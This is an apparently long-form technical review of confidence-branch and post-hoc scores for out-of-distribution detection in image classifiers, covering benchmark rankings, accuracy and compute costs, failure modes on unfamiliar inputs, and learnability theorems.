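There is stronger evidence that the leading scores are good than that the learned values are worse. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compare many pairs of scores without correcting for the number of comparisons. They report that with a correction, every score in a winning group would stay there, but others might join it. The confidence value could therefore be statistically tied with the winners in some settings.

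The choice of OOD images also limits the result. The six datasets consist of house numbers, textures and several collections of scenes, and all differ from the training images in source as well as class. One of them, the resized LSUN set, has the known artefacts. The near group is therefore an easier test than Zhang and colleagues' test of CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

The best post-hoc score in this comparison varied with the network and with the distance of the OOD images. Developers usually don't know that distance, so they need another way to choose a score. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier therefore trained a simple model to recommend scores based on eight measurements of a network's features and weights, such as how tightly the features of each class cluster. They trained it on the VGG-13 networks, then used it to make one shortlist for each of a set of ResNet-18 networks, without using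 any OOD images for them.

A shortlist typically had about eight of the 22 scores. Compared with always using the cosine score, using the best score on the shortlist cut the average shortfall from the best of all 22 by 55% on near-OOD images and 80% on far-OOD images. These figures apply only if the developer then picks the best score from the shortlist, which the method does not help with. A random shortlist of the same size was also better than always using the cosine score, though worse than the recommended one. On ImageNet models and fine-tuned vision transformers, the recommended shortlists were about as good as random ones.

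### How the task and the metric change the ranking

On the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images in FD-Shifts, the branch ranked first by AURC but only sixth by AUROC for separating correct predictions from errors. Its AUROC was 93.7%, the same as MSP's. The branch's network made slightly fewer classification errors, which improves AURC.

ConfidNet moved in the opposite direction on CIFAR-100, from first by AUROC to sixth by AURC. It ranked the answers of its own classifier better than any other score did, but some of the competing classifiers made fewer errors. The AUROC result is more relevant to a developer who can't change the classifier, and the AURC result to one who can choose the whole system.

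AURC also heavily weights errors among the most confident answers, because the first few accepted inputs determine the error rate at low coverage. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier report a related metric, AUGRC, that reduces this effect by counting accepted errors as a share of all inputs. In the ten-image example, score B ranks the misclassified dog first and all four OOD images last.

| Metric (lower is better) | Score A | Score B |
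|---|---|---|
| AURC | 0.256 | 0.406 |
| AUGRC | 0.18 | 0.20 |

Score A is better on both AURC and AUGRC, but its lead almost disappears under AUGRC. When the most confident of the ten predictions is wrong, AURC starts from an error rate of 100% because it divides errors by the number of accepted inputs, whereas AUGRC divides by all ten inputs and starts from 10%.

Rankings can depend even more on whether a test on new classes excludes misclassified familiar images, as Jaeger and colleagues do, or includes them, as the usual OOD test does. On wildlife photographs with new species, the Deep Gamblers reserve ranked eighth by AUROC when these images were excluded and first when they were included. For a classifier trained on house numbers and tested with CIFAR-10 images as OOD, the same change moved the confidence branch from twelfth to eighth.

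Zhang and colleagues also ran a test that counted corrupted photographs, drawings and other unusual pictures of ImageNet classes as familiar. MSP's near-OOD AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. GradNorm, a score based on the size of a gradient, fell less, from 73.0% to 62.7%, which moved it from three points behind MSP to two points ahead.

This test and failure detection sometimes require opposite scores for the same image. If an image of a dog is so blurred that the classifier calls it a cat, this test requires a high score because dogs are a known class, but failure detection requires a low one because the answer is wrong.

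The methods rank differently again on calibration. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the branch had an expected calibration error of 10%, compared with 3% for MSP. When the test also included images of new classes, the branch's error was 4% to 14%, while MSP's was 35% to 57%. MSP remained high on many OOD images even though every answer to them was wrong. On CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, however, the branch's error was 34%, higher than MSP's 28%.

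### What the 2018 results still support

The confidence branch's advantage over MSP on CIFAR-10 has held up on images that are clearly different from the training data. Zhang and colleagues left out the resized image sets and found a far-OOD gain of 2.1 points in AUROC, within the range of the 2018 gains on the pooled images. In the FD-Shifts benchmark, Jaeger and colleagues found that the branch was the best of twelve scores with house numbers as the OOD data. It ranked third with Tiny ImageNet, but that test is less informative because it used the old resized images.

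The evidence is mixed for new classes from the same source as CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues found a gain of 1.8 points on their near-OOD group, which combines CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. In FD-Shifts, the branch and MSP had the same AURC when CIFAR-100 was the OOD data.

Outperforming ODIN is now weaker evidence for the confidence branch than it was. Under Zhang and colleagues' stricter tuning rules, ODIN's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 82.9% for near-OOD images and 88.0% for far-OOD images, both lower than MSP's. The confidence branch beat ODIN there by seven points on near-OOD and five on far-OOD images, but on CIFAR-100 ODIN beat the branch by eight and ten points, respectively.

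DeVries and Taylor had their best results with networks trained on SVHN, but the FD-Shifts results do not confirm the branch's advantage there. With CIFAR-10 images as the OOD data, the branch had an AUROC of 97.4% and MSP had 97.5%, and the branch ranked last of the twelve scores by AURC. It also ranked last at detecting classification errors on in-distribution SVHN images, with an AURC of 7.27, compared with 4.85 for MSP.

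That is not a close replication, however, because Jaeger and colleagues used a small convolutional network for SVHN and did not augment the images. DeVries and Taylor relied on augmentation to keep the classifier making mistakes during training. The reproducibility check for the branch covered only networks trained on CIFAR-10, so it cannot show whether the missing augmentation caused the difference.

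None of the three benchmarks repeats the test on pure random noise, in which DeVries and Taylor's VGG13 did badly on CIFAR-10, so they neither confirm that failure nor give a reason to discount it.

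## The cost in accuracy and computation

Unlike a post-hoc score, a confidence branch can change which images the classifier gets right, because the hint loss changes how the whole network is trained. Accuracy falls by well under one percentage point in most tests, though it falls much more in one. The branch itself needs almost no computation, but a developer who already has a classifier must retrain it to add the branch.

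### Classification errors in 2018

DeVries and Taylor report the classification error of their networks with and without a branch, in percent and averaged over five runs:

| Network | SVHN, without | SVHN, with | CIFAR-10, without | CIFAR-10, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 2.89 | 2.77 | 4.17 | 4.39 |
| WideResNet | 2.77 | 2.66 | 3.25 | 3.46 |
| VGG13 | 3.05 | 2.98 | 5.28 | 5.44 |

The networks with a confidence branch made 16 to 22 more mistakes than those without one on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and 18 to 31 fewer on the 26,032 SVHN test images. DeVries and Taylor conclude that training with a branch neither harms accuracy nor significantly improves it.

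The differences are small enough to support that conclusion for practical purposes. However, all three networks got slightly worse on CIFAR-10 and slightly better on SVHN, which hints at a small real effect on each dataset. DeVries and Taylor do not report how much the five runs varied, so readers cannot tell from their figures whether these effects are real.

### Accuracy on larger datasets

The table shows accuracy in percent from OpenOOD v1.5, with the standard deviation over three runs where Zhang and colleagues report one. It includes Generalized ODIN, another method that changes how the classifier is trained, for comparison.

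| Training data | Ordinary | Confidence branch | Generalized ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.06 ± 0.30 | 94.88 ± 0.05 | 94.70 ± 0.25 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.25 ± 0.10 | 76.59 ± 0.27 | 74.46 ± 0.04 |
| ImageNet-200 | 86.37 ± 0.08 | 85.92 ± 0.07 | 84.56 ± 0.28 |
| ImageNet-1K | 76.18 | 75.63 | 74.85 |

The CIFAR-10 gap of 0.18 points is smaller than the variation between ordinary runs, so it could easily be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gaps on CIFAR-100 (0.66 points) and ImageNet-200 (0.45 points), which are more than two times and five times the larger standard deviation for their respective datasets. Three runs give only a rough idea of the spread, but the branch probably reduces accuracy somewhat on these two datasets.

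The loss in accuracy looks more uniform across datasets when measured as a relative increase in errors. The confidence branch increased errors by 2% to 4% on all four datasets. Generalized ODIN increased errors by 6% to 13%, and its accuracy fell by 2.8 points on CIFAR-100.

The ImageNet-1K gap of 0.55 points is harder to interpret, because it comes from one run and the branch's network was probably a fine-tuned copy of the ordinary one. Some of the change could come from the extra 30 epochs of training rather than the hints. Changing the training does not always lower accuracy. On the same data, the rotation head's network reached 76.55%, slightly above the ordinary one, and AugMix, which changes only the training images, raised accuracy to 77.63%.

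Zhang and colleagues say that special training methods usually lower accuracy by no more than 1%. The confidence branch stayed within that limit on every dataset they tested. CSI, which trains the network to tell altered copies of images apart, lost more on CIFAR-100, where its accuracy was only 61.60%.

### Dropout and the FD-Shifts accuracies

The accuracies in FD-Shifts are harder to compare, because Jaeger and colleagues chose separately for each score whether to use dropout. The network used for MSP and the network with a branch can therefore differ in dropout as well as in the branch.

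On CIFAR-100, the network with the confidence branch was trained with dropout and has a published accuracy of 72.6%, 0.7 points below the 73.3% of an ordinary network trained with dropout. Zhang and colleagues found almost the same gap with a different architecture. MSP's network has a higher published accuracy, 75.1%, but it was trained without dropout, so the branch does not account for the whole 2.5-point difference.

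The same correction is possible for most of the other datasets. ConfidNet never changes the classifier's answers, so its accuracy is the same as an ordinary network's and can supply some of the missing figures. The last column below gives the accuracy of an ordinary network with the same dropout setting as the branch. BREEDS consists of ImageNet photographs sorted into 13 broad classes.

| Data | MSP's network | Branch's network | Ordinary, dropout as for the branch |
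|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.3 | 94.7 | not reported |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1 | 72.6 | 73.3 |
| SVHN | 96.1 | 96.0 | 96.1 |
| BREEDS | 92.7 | 93.0 | 92.7 |
| Wildlife photographs | 76.2 | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| Tissue (CAMELYON-17) | 94.0 | 89.7 | 94.0 |

On CIFAR-10, the network with the confidence branch scored 0.4 points higher than the network used for MSP, but the gain may have nothing to do with the branch. Only the MSP network was trained with dropout, and there is no result for an ordinary network trained without it.

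The tissue task is the large exception. Accuracy fell from 94.0% to 89.7%, and from 73.9% to 66.9% on images from a new hospital. Both networks used dropout, so dropout does not explain the difference. Results on this dataset vary a lot between runs, so Jaeger and colleagues averaged ten runs, but they do not report the spread.

They do not explain the fall either. Hints reduce the influence of difficult images on the classifier, which may matter more here because training lasted only five epochs, compared with 250 on CIFAR, but nobody has tested this. The Deep Gamblers loss also reduces the influence of some images, and its network reached 96.3% on the same task. A developer who adds a branch to a new kind of data should therefore also train an ordinary classifier and compare the two.

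### Parameters and arithmetic

The confidence branch adds very few parameters. The ResNet-18 for CIFAR images has 512 features in its penultimate layer, so a one-layer branch needs 512 weights and one bias. These make up less than 0.005% of the network's total of about 11.2 million parameters.

Its share of the arithmetic is smaller still, because a convolutional layer uses each of its weights at many positions in the image. The four 3×3 convolutions in the first stage, for example, have 36,864 weights each and apply them at 32 × 32 positions:

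$$4 \times 36{,}864 \times 1{,}024 \approx 151 \text{ million multiplications}$$

All the layers together need about 555 million multiplications per image. The branch adds 512 multiplications, roughly one part in a million, and one sigmoid. A hidden layer of 100 units would raise the branch to 51,401 parameters, still under 0.5% of the network. DeVries and Taylor describe the method as requiring very little additional computation, which is accurate for a network that someone is going to train anyway.

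### Retraining or adding a head

Someone who already has a trained classifier must count any further training as added computation. Zhang and colleagues trained their CIFAR networks for 100 epochs, or 5 million images. A training step takes about three times the arithmetic of a forward pass, because the backward pass computes gradients for both the activations and the weights, so the total is equivalent to about 15 million forward passes. Fine-tuning on ImageNet for 30 epochs processes about 36 million images, each much larger than a CIFAR image.

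Retraining also produces a different classifier. Even if its accuracy is the same, it may fail on different images, so any checks of the old classifier have to be repeated.

Training a head on a frozen network avoids this second problem and can take far less computation than retraining the network. The developer can run the 50,000 CIFAR training images through the network once and store their features, which take up about 100 MB. Training a one-layer head on the stored features for 200 epochs then takes less arithmetic than running 30 images through the ResNet-18. Nearly all the computation goes into producing the features, which takes about 1/300 as much as retraining.

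That saving depends on using only one version of each image, which may leave the head with too few mistakes to learn from. If the developer crops and masks the images at random in every epoch, the network must compute new features each time. Over 200 epochs, this takes 10 million forward passes, or two-thirds of the computation used in the 100-epoch training.

ConfidNet requires further training after the classifier is finished. On CIFAR, Jaeger and colleagues trained the classifier for 250 epochs, the confidence head for 200 more, and then the head and its copy of the feature layers for another 20. The copy also slows inference, because each image goes through two networks.

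### The cost of scoring an image

Without input perturbation, the network produces the confidence value and the classification in the same forward pass. Perturbation adds a backward pass and a second forward pass. The backward pass does not compute gradients for the weights, so it takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass, and scoring one image takes about as much as three forward passes. The network also has to keep its intermediate activations in memory for the backward pass, which ordinary inference does not require.

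| Score | Extra training | Work per image |
|---|---|---|
| MSP, maximum logit, energy | none | one forward pass |
| Confidence branch | retraining or fine-tuning | one forward pass |
| Confidence branch with perturbation | the same, plus tuning the step size | two forward passes and one backward pass |
| Head on frozen features | the head only | one forward pass |
| ConfidNet with a fine-tuned copy | the head and the copy | two forward passes |
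| ODIN | none, but two settings to tune | two forward passes and one backward pass |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | none, but one pass over the training data | one forward pass and a search |
| MSP averaged over dropout | a classifier trained with dropout | 50 forward passes in FD-Shifts |

Zhang and colleagues timed the detectors on batches of 200 ImageNet photographs and found that some post-hoc scores, including nearest-neighbour distance and ASH, could take orders of magnitude longer than MSP. Though slow, ASH was the strongest post-hoc score on ImageNet-1K. The rotation head, which needs four versions of each image, was also among the slow methods.

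Nearest-neighbour distance also needs a lot of memory because it stores features of the training images, whereas a confidence branch stores only its weights. Storing 2,048 features for each of ImageNet's 1.2 million training images takes about 10 GB, compared with about 0.1 GB for the ResNet-50 itself. Zhang and colleagues point out that storing training features also makes a system more vulnerable to privacy attacks.

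### Errors that reach the user

A less accurate classifier can still be safer if the system can use its confidence score to reject more of the wrong answers, because users care about how many wrong answers the system accepts.

In a hypothetical comparison, two classifiers each use a threshold that accepts 95% of their correct answers. The ordinary classifier is right on 95.0% of familiar images, and its MSP threshold accepts 40% of its errors and 40% of unfamiliar images. The classifier with a confidence branch is right on 94.5% of familiar images, and its confidence threshold accepts 40% of its errors and 30% of unfamiliar images. Each classifier receives 10,000 familiar images and a varying number of unfamiliar ones.

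| Unfamiliar images | Accepted errors, ordinary | Accepted errors, with branch |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 + 40 = 240 | 220 + 30 = 250 |
| 200 | 200 + 80 = 280 | 220 + 60 = 280 |
| 1,000 | 200 + 400 = 600 | 220 + 300 = 520 |

The branch lets through 20 more errors for every 10,000 familiar images but prevents one error for every ten unfamiliar images. It therefore reduces total errors only when there are more than 200 unfamiliar images for every 10,000 familiar ones.

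The 2018 results allow a similar estimate. With VGG13 on CIFAR-10, the branch added 16 errors per 10,000 familiar images and cut the share of unfamiliar images accepted from 41.6% to 19.2%. Even if all 16 extra errors got past the detector, the branch would make up for them with 72 unfamiliar images per 10,000 familiar ones. With DenseNet, the number is about 180. These estimates assume that the two scores are equally good at catching the other errors on familiar images, and they are affected by the flaws in the 2018 test images. In OpenOOD's CIFAR-100 test there is no break-even point, because the branch was worse at both classification and OOD detection.

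For errors on familiar images alone, AUGRC shows how much better the ranking has to be to make up for lower accuracy. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024), which introduced the metric, gives a formula for it. If $a$ is the accuracy and $A$ is the probability that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one, then

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-A)\,a\,(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

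The first term shrinks to zero as the ranking becomes perfect. The second depends only on accuracy, since even a perfect score leaves errors at thresholds that accept nearly everything. For a classifier with 95% accuracy and an $A$ of 94%, losing one point of accuracy does as much harm as losing about 2.2 points of $A$. At 75% accuracy and an $A$ of 87%, the equivalent loss is about 1.7 points of $A$.

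The FD-Shifts results on CIFAR-100 contain a trade-off in each direction. The last column applies the formula to the published averages.

| Score and network | Accuracy | $A$ | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, without dropout | 75.1% | 87.4% | 5.5% |
| MSP, with dropout | 73.3% | 87.3% | 6.1% |
| ConfidNet, with dropout | 73.3% | 88.9% | 5.7% |
| Confidence branch, with dropout | 72.6% | 84.2% | 6.9% |

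ConfidNet outperforms MSP at equal accuracy because its ranking is better. It loses to the network without dropout, whose 1.8-point lead in accuracy outweighs ConfidNet's 1.5-point lead in ranking. The confidence branch is behind in both accuracy and ranking, and its poorer ranking accounts for most of its deficit against MSP with dropout.

On the tissue images, the lower accuracy alone would have made it hard for the branch to match MSP. AUGRC is about 0.8% for MSP and 2.0% for the branch. The branch's classifier is right 89.7% of the time, so the branch would have had to rank right answers above wrong ones 97% of the time to match MSP's AUGRC. It did so 84% of the time.

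## Why a branch trained on familiar data can miss unfamiliar inputs

The hint loss trains a confidence branch to output low values on familiar images that the classifier tends to get wrong, so the branch can flag an unfamiliar image only if it responds to that image as it does to those mistakes. The survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Hong, Yue and colleagues, 2024) notes that methods that learn confidence from familiar data alone assume hard familiar images can stand in for unfamiliar ones. DeVries and Taylor directly tested such a stand-in only for choosing the detection threshold.

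### Two images that break the assumption

Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier receives a blurred photograph of a dog that could just as well be a cat. The classifier gets half of the training images with similar features wrong, so at $\lambda = 0.1$ the best confidence value is 0.17, and the detector flags the photograph as out-of-distribution. The classifier then receives a sharp photograph of a bus, which is not a CIFAR-10 class. The bus has almost the same features as trucks, which the classifier gets right 99% of the time, so the confidence value is about 0.91 and the detector accepts the photograph.

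| | Features like those of frequent mistakes | Features like those of easy images |
|---|---|---|
| **Known class** | blurred dog: flagged | sharp truck: accepted |
| **Unknown class** | fox that looks half dog, half cat: flagged | bus: accepted |

The branch handles the truck and the fox correctly, and its success as an OOD detector depends on how common such cases are. Flagging the dog is still useful to someone who wants to catch any wrong answer.

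Li and colleagues likewise distinguish, for scores computed from logits, between uncertainty about which known label fits and uncertainty about whether any known label fits. They conclude that using a classifier trained only on familiar classes to detect OOD inputs is fundamentally flawed. That seems too strong in practice, since the confidence branch and most other scores do much better than chance on many test sets. But it explains why good results on one kind of unfamiliar image are little evidence of good results on another.

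Medical imaging studies give some evidence on where the assumption holds. Hong and colleagues describe a study in which a confidence branch clearly beat MSP at detecting images from the wrong type of scanner or the wrong part of the body. The study did not test harder cases, such as a new disease in the usual kind of scan. Evidential deep learning, which also learns uncertainty from familiar data alone, did worse than MSP at detecting new retinal diseases.

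### What the shared features leave out

Because the branch usually works from the penultimate features alone, it cannot separate images that share them, which puts a ceiling on detection. Suppose that for 60% of bus photographs, the features follow the same distribution as those of familiar images. Any score computed from the features ranks these buses no better than chance. Even if it detected all the other buses, its AUROC could not exceed

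$$0.6 \times 50\% + 0.4 \times 100\% = 70\%$$

and a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images would accept at least 57% of the buses. The ceiling is the same for MSP, energy and the Mahalanobis distance, since all of them start from these features.

To make familiar and unfamiliar features overlap, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on only three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) and used dogs as the unfamiliar class. The features of dogs largely overlapped with those of cats, and detecting dogs by Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of 53.7%. Training had not produced features that separate cats from dogs because separating cats from airplanes and trucks doesn't require them.

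The information needed to detect an OOD input can also lie in feature directions that a score doesn't use. Choosing the best directions for each OOD dataset, which requires OOD data, raised the AUROC of Li and colleagues' Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average. This problem is worse for a one-layer branch, because it reduces all the features to a single weighted sum. Training picks weights that predict mistakes on familiar images, but a new class may differ from the known ones in some other direction.

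Models that classify rows of a table provide similar evidence. In *CCD*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026) found that MSP had an AUROC below 24% on four tables, so it usually ranked unknown classes as more familiar than known ones. On three of the four, a nearest-neighbour distance reached 84% to 87%, so the data contained information that the class probabilities had lost. MSP also did poorly because all the test rows came from new sources, such as new users, which lowered the model's confidence even on the known classes.

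### When the features of a class collapse together

Late in training, the features of each class often contract towards the class mean, while the class means spread out evenly. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured this effect, called neural collapse, in their classifiers, including those trained with the hint loss.

In the extreme case of feature collapse, all training images of a class have identical features. The branch can then produce only one confidence value per class on the training data, ten in all for CIFAR-10. An easy cat image and a hard one get the same value, so the branch can't learn what makes a cat hard to classify. Real networks don't collapse this completely, and Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier note that collapse often occurs on the training images but not on the test images.

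Collapse can also help detection. Harun and colleagues found that stronger collapse improved OOD detection. In a benchmark study that cites this result, scores based on class means and decision boundaries did better on more collapsed networks, while scores based on gradients or on the overall shape of the feature distribution did better on less collapsed ones. The measurements of collapse correlated with the ranking of the scores at 0.37 to 0.70, depending on the training method. Collapse may plausibly help distance scores, which benefit from tight classes, and hurt a learned branch, which needs variation within classes, but this is a conjecture that the correlations do not test.

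### Earlier layers and separate encoders

An obvious remedy is to attach the branch to an earlier layer, where more of the image's detail survives, or to give it an encoder of its own. A clean test would train the hint loss with branches at several depths and compare them on new classes. The experiments that come closest changed other things as well:

| Experiment | What the branch received | Why it doesn't settle the question |
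|---|---|---|
| Lu, Zeng and colleagues | an average of three early decoder layers | the task was translation |
| Corbière and colleagues | a fine-tuned copy of the feature layers | they tested errors on familiar images |
| Bitterwolf and colleagues | a separate network | they trained the branch on outliers |

Only the last of these measured OOD detection on images, and there the separate network did slightly worse than shared features.

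An earlier layer can supply missing information, but the gains may be limited because the training signal still comes from mistakes on familiar images. In Li and colleagues' three-class network, predicting confusions among airplanes, cats and trucks would not require an encoder to separate cats from dogs any more than classifying the images did.

### Far from the training data

Most of these image classifiers use ReLU units, which leave positive inputs unchanged and set negative ones to zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every output before the softmax or sigmoid is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that as an input $x$ is multiplied by a growing factor $\alpha$, it eventually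 enters one region and stays there.

They apply this to the class probabilities, but it holds for a confidence branch too. Its output $u$ before the sigmoid is one more output of the same kind of network, so beyond some point on the ray

$$u(\alpha x) = s\alpha + t$$

where $s$ and $t$ are constants for that direction. If $s$ is positive, $c$ tends to 1. If $s$ is negative, $c$ tends to 0, and if $s$ is exactly zero, $c$ stays at a constant.

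Training on familiar data does not determine which of these happens. Take a branch with a single input number $x$, where all the training data lie between 0 and 1, and let

$$u(x) = 2 + k\,\max(0,\, x-2)$$

The second term is zero on all the training data, so the loss is the same for every $k$.

| $k$ | $c$ on the training data | $c$ at $x = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.99995 |
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
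| −1 | 0.88 | 0.002 |

The random starting weights and the regularisation settle the value of $k$, and the examples have no say in it.

The result is worse for the softmax than for a confidence branch, whose output can at least tend to 0. If no two classes have the same weights within a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) tends to 1 along almost every ray.

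Both results require inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded. Hein and colleagues therefore note that their theorem doesn't apply directly to images. They tested its construction by scaling up images of random noise until the classifier gave some class a probability of 99.9%. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the median scaling factor was 8.1. After they moved the pixel values back into the valid range, 99.9% of the images still had a top probability above 95%.

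They did not test a confidence branch in this way. DeVries and Taylor's noise results varied widely with the architecture, as one would expect if the training data left $c$ undetermined for such images. But the noise images lie within the valid range, so the argument about rays does not prove that this caused the variation.

Training a classifier to be uncertain about noise also does little to lower its confidence on unfamiliar images that resemble the training data. When Hein and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier this way, its average top probability on noise fell from 82.5% to 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes. On CIFAR-100 images, it fell only from 76.4% to 76.1%.

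### Raising the confidence value on purpose

An attacker can also raise $c$ deliberately by changing the pixels, much as the optional perturbation step of DeVries and Taylor does.

Hein and colleagues ran a stronger search of this kind on the class probabilities, changing pixel values in noise images by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average top probability reached 100% for ordinary classifiers on all four training sets. The same search should work on a confidence branch, since the slopes of $c$ with respect to the pixels are just as easy to compute. A guaranteed limit on confidence requires a different kind of branch and training, as in ProoD.

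### Why more classes might make things worse

The number of classes alone can't explain why the branch does worse than MSP on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Having more classes makes detection harder for almost every score, and the branch also fails on tissue images with only two classes.

| Possible cause | Status |
|---|---|
| The hint loss damages the features | partly tested, and unlikely to be the main cause |
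| More familiar images are ambiguous | partly tested, and not sufficient |
| Too few training errors | observed on small datasets, conjecture for many classes |
| A one-layer branch is too simple | conjecture |
| The budget suits only ten classes | conjecture |

Damaged features are unlikely to be the main cause, because Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found post-hoc scores that detected OOD images well on networks trained with the hint loss.

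Ambiguous familiar images can greatly weaken a detector that gives them low scores. Suppose all unfamiliar images score above the ambiguous familiar ones and below the clear ones. If 5% of familiar images are ambiguous, AUROC is 95% and FPR95 is 0%. If 25% are, AUROC falls to 75% and FPR95 rises to 100%. MSP is also low on ambiguous images, so this explains the gap only if ambiguity affects the branch more strongly. The tests on new classes by Jaeger and colleagues offer a partial check, because they leave out familiar images that the classifier gets wrong but keep ambiguous ones that it happens to get right. The branch still did worse than MSP on CIFAR-100, so low scores for misclassified images cannot be the whole reason.

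The branch may have too few training errors to learn from on CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images per class. A network can memorise most of these images and still get many new ones wrong, as the classifier of Corbière and colleagues did. The few training mistakes left for the branch may not be typical of the mistakes on new images. This explanation fits ImageNet-1K less well. A ResNet-50 with 76% test accuracy normally gets many of its training images wrong, yet the branch performed worse than MSP there too.

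The branch's simplicity might matter because a one-layer branch computes $u$ as a linear function of the features. If an image's features lie halfway between the means of two classes, its $u$ is the average of the values at those means. When both classes have a confidence value of 0.91, the image in between also gets 0.91, however uncertain its class is. The network can avoid this during training by giving ambiguous images weaker features or features in a separate direction. It would have to do this for 45 pairs of classes when there are ten classes, and for 4,950 pairs when there are 100. Adding a hidden layer to the branch would be a simple way to test whether linearity matters.

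The budget is the weakest candidate, since its exact value hardly mattered in DeVries and Taylor's tests, although those covered only ten-class data.

### What the learnability theorems prove

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues ask whether any algorithm can learn OOD detection from familiar data alone. They call the task learnable for a collection of pairs of familiar and unfamiliar distributions if, as the training set grows, a single algorithm's expected error on every pair approaches the lowest its class of models allows.

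If the collection contains all possible pairs of familiar and unfamiliar distributions, learning to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar data alone is impossible for any class of models in which at least two detectors classify some input differently. This is because familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. For example, 20% of each might fall in the same region and look alike there.

| Share of unfamiliar inputs in use | Error if the detector accepts the region | Error if it rejects the region |
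|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 18% |
| 90% | 18% | 2% |

The right choice depends on how common unfamiliar inputs will be, and familiar training data contain no information about that.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for AUROC, even though AUROC does not depend on this share. Suppose some wolves look just like dogs and some buses look just like trucks. The best ranking for detecting wolves puts those dogs below the trucks, but the best ranking for detecting buses puts those trucks below the dogs, so no single score can produce both rankings.

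The 2022 paper proves that even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, the task is unlearnable if the class of models has limited capacity, can reject any given input, and includes at least one detector that accepts infinitely many inputs. The capacity condition normally holds for a neural network of fixed size. For fully connected ReLU networks, including those that use softmax or energy scores, learning without overlap is possible exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough.

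Digital images meet the finiteness condition, since a CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values with 256 levels each, but that still allows about $10^{7398}$ possible images. We can therefore conclude very little about a training set of 50,000 images from a guarantee for training sets that grow without limit.

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) strengthen the negative result by showing that separation alone does not make detection learnable, even with no restriction on the models and even if the number of examples needed may differ between distributions. They also show that detection becomes learnable under modest extra assumptions, such as that every unfamiliar input lies more than a known distance $\tau$ from all familiar ones. A detector can then safely accept everything within $\tau$ of a training example, which amounts to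 a nearest-neighbour score with a fixed threshold. Separation combined with smoothly varying densities is also enough.

These theorems apply to every score that uses only familiar data, so they are no reason to prefer MSP or energy to a confidence branch. They show that no single method works for all unfamiliar data, but not that a particular detector will fail on a particular test set. Fang and colleagues therefore recommend different algorithms for different situations. They expect detection to be learnable when the unfamiliar images differ clearly in both content and style, but warn that it may not be for close pairs such as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The nearest-neighbour guarantee also requires the gap $\tau$ to exist in the space where the detector measures distance, and there was no such gap between cats and dogs in the features of the three-class network.
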